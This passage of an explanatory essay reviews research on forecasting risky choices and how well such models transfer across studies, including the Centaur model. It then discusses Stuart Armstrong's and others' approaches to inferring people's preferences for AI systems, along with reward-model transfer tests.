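If δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 1 per cent chance counts as 9 per cent and a 90 per cent chance counts as 75 per cent. This can explain why someone pays more for a lottery ticket than it is worth on average.

Both theories assume that the same few numbers apply to every gamble, so a forecaster can estimate them from a handful of problems and then predict choices between any other gambles.

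### Ten thousand problems from one study

Machine-learning methods make weaker assumptions about the form of people's preferences, so they need more data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin and colleagues (2019) argued that a shortage of data was the main obstacle to using these methods, and presented a dataset of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems.

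Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems. They fitted neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many adjustable numbers, to about 9,000 of the problems and tested the networks on the rest. They constrained some networks to follow a theory. One had to multiply utilities by probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, but its utility curve could take any shape.

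| Model | What a gamble's value can depend on | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a fitted curve | Its own prizes and their true probabilities | 81.41 |
| Prospect theory, with fitted curves | Its own prizes and their decision weights | 82.33 |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two weighting curves, mixed according to both gambles | 84.15 |
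| Unconstrained network | Anything about either gamble | 84.81 |

The largest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was paired with, so two options seem to be enough to produce context effects. The mixture of theories did almost as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data, and readers can inspect its four curves. Still, the total gain over expected utility was 3.4 percentage points.

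These results measure how well the models predict new problems from the same study. Peterson and colleagues found similar results with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants. This is a somewhat harder test, but the same team designed both experiments.

### The same networks in another study

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested models on datasets other than the ones used to fit them. They found evidence of dataset bias, meaning that a network fitted to one dataset partly reproduces that dataset's peculiarities and so predicts others less well.

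Thomas and colleagues found that choices in the large online dataset were consistently closer to an even split than in other data when one gamble was plainly worse than the other, such as a 50 per cent chance of $10 against a 60 per cent chance of $10. They suspected that the online participants' choices were noisier. If 30 per cent of participants pick at random, for instance, 15 per cent of all participants will take the worse gamble even though nobody prefers it.

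In a test of this, a network fitted to a laboratory study, with noise added to its predictions, predicted the online choices better than any other model except those fitted to the online data. Adding noise assumes that people in the two studies have similar preferences but make different amounts of error when choosing. This adjustment is much like the scale factor that travel modellers use for questionnaire answers.

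Problems in which one gamble was plainly worse were among those where prospect theory lagged furthest behind the unconstrained network. The mixture of theories handles these problems by predicting that a fixed share of choices will go to the worse gamble. Given this finding, part of its advantage over prospect theory may come from capturing how carefully people answered online, which would be of little use in predicting which insurance policy someone will buy after an hour with an adviser.

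### Measuring transfer across 44 samples

Two datasets can show that a model sometimes fails to transfer, but not how often it fails. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) brings together 44 samples from 14 papers in experimental economics. One paper supplied 30 of the samples, each from a different country. The samples contain about 121,000 answers, each giving one person's certainty equivalent for a gamble with two possible prizes.

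They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two general-purpose methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, to sort gambles into groups, then predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction mainly on the answers to similar gambles.

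The error of a prediction rule *f* on a sample of *m* answers is

e = √[(1/*m*) × sum of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)²],

where *x* is a gamble and *y* is the value somebody put on it. Andrews and colleagues use this to define three measures:

- **Raw transfer error** is the error, in dollars, when a model fitted to one sample predicts the answers in another.
- **Transfer shortfall** is the raw transfer error divided by the smallest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new sample itself.
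- **Transfer deterioration** is the raw transfer error divided by the error of the same model when fitted to the new sample.

Suppose a firm fits a model to people in Illinois, and its predictions for people in California have an error of $6. Refitting the model in California would reduce the error to $5, and the best available model fitted there would have an error of $4. The shortfall is 6/4 = 1.5 and the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. A forecaster can use the shortfall to choose between models and the deterioration to see how much she would gain by collecting new data. A low deterioration doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that is equally bad everywhere also has one.

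With 44 samples, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to fit a model to one sample and test it on another. Andrews and colleagues calculated the error for each pair and reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A new study adds one unseen sample, which makes 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs. If the unseen sample is no more likely than the others to be unusual, a forecaster's pair is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. At least 90 per cent of the 1,892 observed errors lie within the range, so there is at least an 86 per cent chance (0.9 × 1,892/1,980) that the forecaster's error will too.

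This calculation has its own bridging assumption, about studies rather than preferences. The new study may differ from the old ones in any way, as long as nobody could have predicted how. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues note that McFadden's forecast would probably not satisfy this condition, because one of his two sets of data came from before BART opened and the other from after. Applying the method there would require data from before and after several comparable changes.

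### Better at home, worse away

Within a single sample, the general-purpose methods predicted slightly better than the economic theories. Each of them beat both theories in 38 of the 44 samples. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

The order reversed across samples. The exact ranges are in Wu's thesis, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), which includes the latest version of the study.

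| Model | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration | Raw transfer error ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 | 2.56–16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 | 2.46–15.99 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 | 2.75–33.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 | 2.71–31.39 |

The lower ends are almost the same, so every method sometimes transfers well, but the methods differ in the bad cases. In the worst pair, the random forest's error was 33 times the smallest achievable, compared with 6 times for prospect theory and 4.4 times for expected utility.

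The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35 per cent of pairs, though rarely by much. A forecaster who chooses prospect theory therefore gives up some accuracy in a minority of cases but avoids a few very large errors. Measured by shortfall, expected utility did even better than prospect theory in the bad cases, although it had fitted individual samples worst.

The general-purpose methods also transferred worse when Andrews and colleagues treated each paper, rather than each group of participants, as one sample. The gap narrowed when they fitted every method to three samples instead of one, which suggests that more varied data help the general-purpose methods most.

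### Why the order reverses

An obvious explanation is that flexible methods overfit, meaning they fit patterns in one sample that do not recur in others. For example, people in one country might like prizes that contain a lucky number. A random forest trained on their choices could pick up this preference, and its predictions would then be wrong elsewhere.

Andrews and colleagues checked this explanation by fitting each method in one of the 30 national samples and testing it in another. People in 29 of the countries had valued the same 28 gambles, and people in the other had valued 24 of those. Overfitting to one country's habits should have hurt the random forest here as well, but the methods' ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable.

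They then pooled the same answers from all the countries and treated each of the 24 shared gambles as a separate sample, so each method had to predict the value of one gamble from answers about another. The economic theories now did much better, by an even wider margin than in the main comparison.

In the worked example from earlier, one group values a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3, and a forecaster fits both expected utility and a decision tree to that single answer. A second group values the same gamble at $4. Both methods predict $3, so both are wrong by $1. A third group values a 10 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3 again, even though this gamble always pays at least $10.

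When only the people change, all the methods are at the same disadvantage, because the old data don't show how the new people differ. To predict choices between new gambles, a method needs a rule relating the values of different gambles. The economic theories supply such a rule, whereas a random forest has to approximate one from the gambles in the sample.

Three of the 44 samples varied the probabilities but kept the prizes the same. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to one of these and tested them on another sample, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other pairs of samples. This is a measured example of the weakness of models fitted to a narrow range of contexts. Forecasters can check for that narrowness in advance. The researchers predicted the ratio of the two models' errors from a description of the gambles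 in both samples, without using any of the answers. Their squared error was 70 per cent lower than if they had guessed the same ratio every time.

The study covers only gambles with two prizes, and each model makes one prediction per gamble for everyone in a sample. The study therefore does not show whether a model fitted to Ruth's choices between small gambles would predict which pension she picks. It also leaves out methods that combine the two approaches. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, which gives machine-learning algorithms inputs based on behavioural theory. This might keep the theory's rule for relating gambles while correcting its errors on familiar ones.

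### Centaur: one model for many experiments

Instead of adding theory, a modeller can fit a flexible model to so many kinds of choice that few new tasks will be entirely unlike the old ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built their model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means training it further on additional data.

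The data, called Psych-101, consist of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the experiments' topics include risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas. The team transcribed each experiment into ordinary language, including the instructions and every choice in order. Centaur uses the instructions and a participant's choices so far to assign a probability to each possible next choice.

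The team first tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from these experiments. It gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent, on a geometric average, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment and 56 per cent for Llama without the fine-tuning. This tested new people on familiar tasks, so it corresponds to the comparison in which Andrews and colleagues found that flexible methods had no disadvantage.

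Other tests changed the task:

- **A new story.** In one well-known experiment, participants choose a spaceship, which takes them to one of two planets, where they choose again and may find treasure. Psych-101 includes this version. The test used one with magic carpets instead of spaceships.
- **A new structure.** Psych-101 includes experiments in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn how well each pays. The test added a third option.
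- **A new domain.** The team had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and then tested Centaur on one.

Centaur predicted people's choices better than plain Llama in all three, and better than a specialised psychological model in the first two. The team had no suitable psychological model to compare it with in the third. Six further experiments outside Psych-101, including some on moral decisions and economic games, gave similar results.

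The magic carpets are the easiest of these tests, because the underlying choice is the same and only the words differ. The logic problems are the hardest, but they are new only in the sense that Psych-101 doesn't include them, since a language model is trained on a lot of text about logic before any fine-tuning. Still, a model fitted to one set of tasks usually can't make predictions about a different kind of task, just as prospect theory can't predict how people will answer a logic puzzle.

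### What Centaur's critics dispute

One objection is that Centaur may predict well without using the task description. Because its input includes a participant's earlier choices, it can often succeed by continuing a pattern, such as a tendency to repeat whatever was last rewarded. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in 2025 by replacing the instructions with an order to pick one particular option every time. Centaur still tended to predict the participants' original choices. If Centaur generally predicts this way, it will be less reliable for a person's first choice in an unfamiliar situation, when there is no pattern to continue.

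Critics also object to treating Centaur as an account of how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well on its own benchmark, but raises theoretical concerns about inferring that a model that reproduces people's behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is also about the limits of prediction as explanation. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues describe ways Centaur behaves unlike people. For example, people can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas Centaur could repeat more than 200.

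Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory. They also show how it could help produce explanations that people can understand. Participants in one experiment chose between two products using ratings. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy, and turned its description into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the formula had not. In some of these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings overall. After the researchers revised the formula to cover such cases, it predicted as well as Centaur.

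This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can learn anything from an opaque model, but not to the objection about digits, which matters for forecasting as well as for theory. Someone choosing between twenty insurance policies may forget the early ones, and a model with a far better memory could fail to predict how this affects her choice unless its training data happened to include examples of this.

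Work on such models continues, including with smaller ones, as in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). Wu suggests applying the measures of transfer to language models that simulate people. Reproducing known experimental results would count as performance within a sample, and the setting a forecaster wants to predict would be the new sample. To estimate the likely size of the errors, the forecaster would need human choices from many such settings, though not necessarily from the one being predicted.

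## How a saver would feel if poor: inferring preferences about distant situations

Researchers can test a model of risky choice by offering people new gambles, but they can't directly test a claim about what someone would want in a situation she has never been in and may never reach. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed such a case, a well-off person thinking about poverty. He was working out how a machine could learn a person's preferences and act on them, so a wrong inference could harm the person as well as produce a wrong forecast.

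He compared three statements about her:

1. If she were poor, she would put spending ahead of saving.
2. She now says that if she were poor, she would put saving ahead of spending.
3. She now says that if she were poor, she would ask her personal accountant for the best plan for poor people.

The first is about what she would prefer once she was poor, and the second is her present view of the matter. The third wrongly assumes that poor people have personal accountants. Armstrong discards it as a factual mistake, though it may still be evidence that she generally wants to follow expert advice.

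A forecaster wants to know whether the first statement is true and can use the second only as evidence. That evidence is ambiguous, because the saver may be predicting how she would feel or saying how she would like to behave. Armstrong treats the second statement as a meta-preference, a preference about what her preferences should be.

The first two statements both cause trouble for a machine that acts on her behalf. The first describes a preference she doesn't have now, and it may depend on how she became poor. Armstrong mentions medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment. Someone ruined by medical bills might want a reserve against the next illness, while someone who lost her savings in a bad investment might see little point in rebuilding them. A forecaster could estimate how likely each route is and average over them. But a machine that influences her life could also affect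 which one happens, and so help to create the preferences it is supposed to be learning.

She may later reject the second statement. Suppose the machine locks away a fifth of her income because she asked for this while she was rich. Once poor, she may need the money for food and resent her earlier self. Her earlier preference may still be the right one to follow, since people sometimes bind themselves precisely because they expect to change their minds. Armstrong does not choose between the two preferences, and hopes his method would produce an acceptable result whichever one it weights more heavily.

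### Adding up small comparisons

The method starts with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a mental model the person is using, and is weighted by how strongly she feels. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged.

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because behaviour alone does not determine them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing this. Even a rule that favours simpler explanations can't exclude the possibility that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The saver's bank records are equally consistent with her wanting to save and doing so, and with her wanting to spend and reliably doing the opposite. Someone forecasting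 her behaviour can ignore the difference, because both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a machine meant to give her what she wants has to distinguish between them.

People have few partial preferences in mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes to bring out more of them with brief hypothetical questions, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. The questions have to be brief because a long description could create a preference instead of revealing one. The machine would estimate the person's reactions instead of asking every question, treating each question as if it were the first she met in, say, a particular week.

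Armstrong expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices they later rationalise. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both, but that the pattern of contradictions is informative. Short questions have another drawback in the saver's case, because a short question about poverty will probably bring to mind whatever picture of it she already has, including the accountant. A longer description could correct that picture, but it could also sway her answer.

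The machine then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to every possible situation. Fear of one alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The machine gives less weight to judgements about extreme or unfamiliar situations, even when the person feels sure of them, and adjusts the weights of the rest according to her meta-preferences. Finally, it adds the weighted preferences together into a single utility function.

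Armstrong expects compromises between conflicting preferences to emerge from this sum, but that depends on the form of the sum. Suppose the saver, now poor, has £100 a month to divide. Her earlier wish to save has a weight of 3 and her new wish to spend has a weight of 2. If every pound counts the same, the machine saves all £100, or nothing if the weights are reversed. Now suppose the value of each use grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The machine then maximises 3 log(*s*) + 2 log(100 − *s*), where *s* is the amount saved. It saves £60, or £40 with the weights reversed. Armstrong's hope that it won't matter much which judgement gets priority is reasonable in the second case but not in the first.

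### Oranges after a week of apples

In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong bases his case for assessing preferences over time on a person who gets bored after a week of apples and wants an orange, but doesn't foresee this. A forecaster who asks her on Wednesday what she will want on Saturday will get the wrong answer, however carefully he words the question. If he watches her for a few weeks instead, he will see her switch to oranges.

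The forecaster still has to work out why she eats oranges at weekends. Armstrong also mentions a person who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. In ordinary weeks, both people make the same choices. If each spends five days travelling without any fruit, the woman who gets bored of apples should want an apple on Saturday, while the other person should still want an orange. A long record of the woman's choices lets the forecaster correct her mistake about herself, but he needs to see some unusual weeks to find the rule she follows.

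Armstrong notes that in theory a meta-preference could serve the same purpose at a single moment. On Wednesday she may already want to be free to follow her changing tastes. A machine with this information could let her choose on Saturday, but the information wouldn't help a shopkeeper decide how many oranges to order.

Some evidence suggests that a single assessment goes out of date quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons recurred throughout. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted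 a model to each person's answers from one session and used it to predict that person's later answers. For the 153 least stable people, the prediction errors grew significantly with time for three of the four starting sessions the researchers tried.

These results support Armstrong's advice but also show its limits. People may change an answer because they have thought further or because they are tired, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. A machine should presumably follow changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from fatigue. Armstrong also warns that a longer period gives preferences more time to drift and other people more opportunity to manipulate them. However long a machine watches the saver while she is rich, it will not learn from this what she wants when she is poor.

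### Staying out of ambiguous situations

If a person's combined preferences give no clear verdict on a situation, Armstrong advises avoiding it. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* uses the example of a race bred to be willing slaves. Slavery normally involves coercion and misery, but here it does not, so we can't rely on our usual objections to decide how to treat these beings. Armstrong sees no point in freeing them, but we can still decide not to create them. He would therefore automatically penalise situations in which the things usually associated with a strong preference no longer occur together. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty, and novelty alone does not trigger it, so a world with spaceships and present-day morality would be fine.

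One commenter gave a good statistical reason for the penalty. A machine that searches for the best situation will tend to find one it has overrated. Underrating a good situation only makes it miss an opportunity, but badly overrating a terrible one makes it bring that situation about.

Suppose the machine knows that a familiar situation is worth 6. Of twenty unfamiliar situations, nineteen are worth 3 and one is worth 12. The machine's estimate for each unfamiliar situation is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low.

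- **No penalty.** The machine almost certainly rates at least one of the poor situations at 8. If it rates the best one at 17, it chooses that and gets 12. If it rates the best one at 7, it chooses a poor one and gets 3. The average is 7.5.
- **A penalty of 5 on unfamiliar situations.** The poor ones now rate at most 3. The machine gets 12 half the time and otherwise stays with the familiar 6, for an average of 9.
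- **A penalty of 12.** The machine never leaves the familiar situation and always gets 6.

A moderate penalty helps, but a heavy one is worse than having no penalty. To choose the right size, the designers would need to know how large the machine's errors are in situations nobody has experienced.

The machine also has to recognise ambiguity. It could look for questions whose answers change when reworded, but the saver may say she would save however the question is worded, and be wrong every time. Broken associations are also an unreliable sign of ambiguity. Poverty is an ordinary idea, yet her preferences about it conflict. Armstrong says that the old associations around sexuality have broken down, and that people can be content with the result on reflection. A society that applied his penalty without a strong wish to respect such reflection might have prevented the change. He accepts that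 the penalty favours the status quo and thinks prudence justifies this. His argument is easier to accept for irreversible changes than for ones people could try and then abandon.

The advice does not help a forecaster, because the saver may become poor whether or not anyone thinks she should avoid poverty.

### Steiner's objection

Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could probably extend partial preferences to all situations. Charlie Steiner disagreed in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* and the discussion below it. His main point is that the training data do not determine how to generalise beyond them, so that information has to come from the model and how people train it.

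His example is someone who wants to stay healthy. At present, this wish leads to much the same choices as a wish to keep her organs in a particular condition. With better technology, the two wishes could lead to different choices, because a person who cares about health in general might be happy to become a cyborg, while one who cares about her organs would refuse.

The saver's accounts have the same gap. Suppose she has put aside a fifth of her income every year, on earnings between £40,000 and £90,000. She may save a fifth whatever she earns, or she may save a fifth when she earns more than £25,000 and nothing otherwise. Both rules fit every year, but on an income of £12,000 she would save £2,400 under the first and nothing under the second.

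A commenter replied that generalisation is a central problem in machine learning, and that researchers will have to solve it anyway to build very capable AI. Steiner answered that "generalisation" covers several different tasks, and that getting better at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, a program trained to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may become excellent at reading new examples of those numbers but still be unable to convert 33.

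The commenter also suggested that the machine doesn't need to generalise perfectly if it asks questions at the right times. It could find every reasonable generalisation, construct cases where they give different results, and put those cases to the person. This is an efficient way to choose questions, and a single one about an income of £12,000 would distinguish the saver's two rules. But her answer, that she would save, is Armstrong's second statement, and the forecaster wanted to know about the first.

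Steiner's reply was similar. People are also unreliable outside the situations they know, and they may answer the hardest questions with complete confidence. He thinks the machine has to model how a person arrives at her answers instead of simply trusting them. Economists can do this for hungry shoppers because hunger comes and goes. For the saver, a modeller would need to study other people before and after they became poor and assume she resembles them.

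### Starting from reasons

Tan and colleagues doubt that modellers should start from preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. They argue that a modeller who doesn't know why someone prefers an option is unlikely to extend that person's preferences to new options in a way the person would endorse. Even a huge list of the person's comparisons would give little or no guidance in a novel choice.

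They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values. She then weighs those evaluations against each other, as far as she can, in a way that depends on the context. Finally, she acts on the result. The saver might judge a savings plan by how secure it makes her, how well her family eats this month and whether she can help her sister, before forming a preference.

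The second step can fail when a person has no settled preference to predict. Tan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither country without regarding them as equally good. Armstrong's weighted sum would hide this by producing either a ranking or an exact tie.

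Reasons seem more likely than bare preferences to stay the same when circumstances change. The saver will probably care about security and her family's meals whether she is rich or poor. But if poverty changes how she weighs one against the other, the forecaster needs an assumption about that change as well as her reasons. Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead aim to follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. Such an assistant might help the saver put money aside but keep it within reach, without first working out what she would want if poor.

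*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) assumes that what a person wants from a robot stays fixed underneath, while the context changes how much each feature matters. A person who values safety over speed doesn't care how close the robot's arm comes to a cold stove, but cares a good deal once the stove is hot. The robot learns these effects of context by showing people two scenes and asking in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. It then learns separately how people trade the features off.

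With simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But the researchers had built the simulated users to fit the assumption, so this result shows how much the assumption helps when it is true. In a study with real users, 12 people were able to teach the robot their own contextual preferences. The saver would fit such a model if poverty changed only how much a given sum contributes to her security, but not if it made her care less about security.

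### Trying preference models in other contexts

Developers shape how language models answer by using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models work on collections of judgements they weren't trained on. One model, trained on a collection called HelpSteer3, correctly predicted 79.3 per cent of new judgements from the same collection. On another collection about helpfulness, from the AI company Anthropic, it predicted 61.0 per cent correctly, while a model trained on that collection reached 72.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the HelpSteer3 model's improvement over chance was only about half that of the model trained on Anthropic's collection.

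This was one of the worse cases. Across all the pairs of collections, which covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, transfer lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average. The collections also differed in several ways at once. The two in this case had different questions and labelling methods, and the preferred replies in HelpSteer3 were about seven times as long. As with the gambles, a fall in accuracy does not show whether the model learned patterns peculiar to one collection or people wanted different things in the two settings.

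*PairPref* (2026) tests whether language models use a preference only where it fits. Each test gives a model a remembered user preference and two situations, only one of which calls for using it. When eight models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs. The proportion was almost the same for pairs in which the model had already picked the right reply to both situations from a list. In one case the user liked pour-over coffee, but the only coffee available came from an urn. The model's answer began "Skip the urn" and recommended waiting for coffee until the user could get to another shop.
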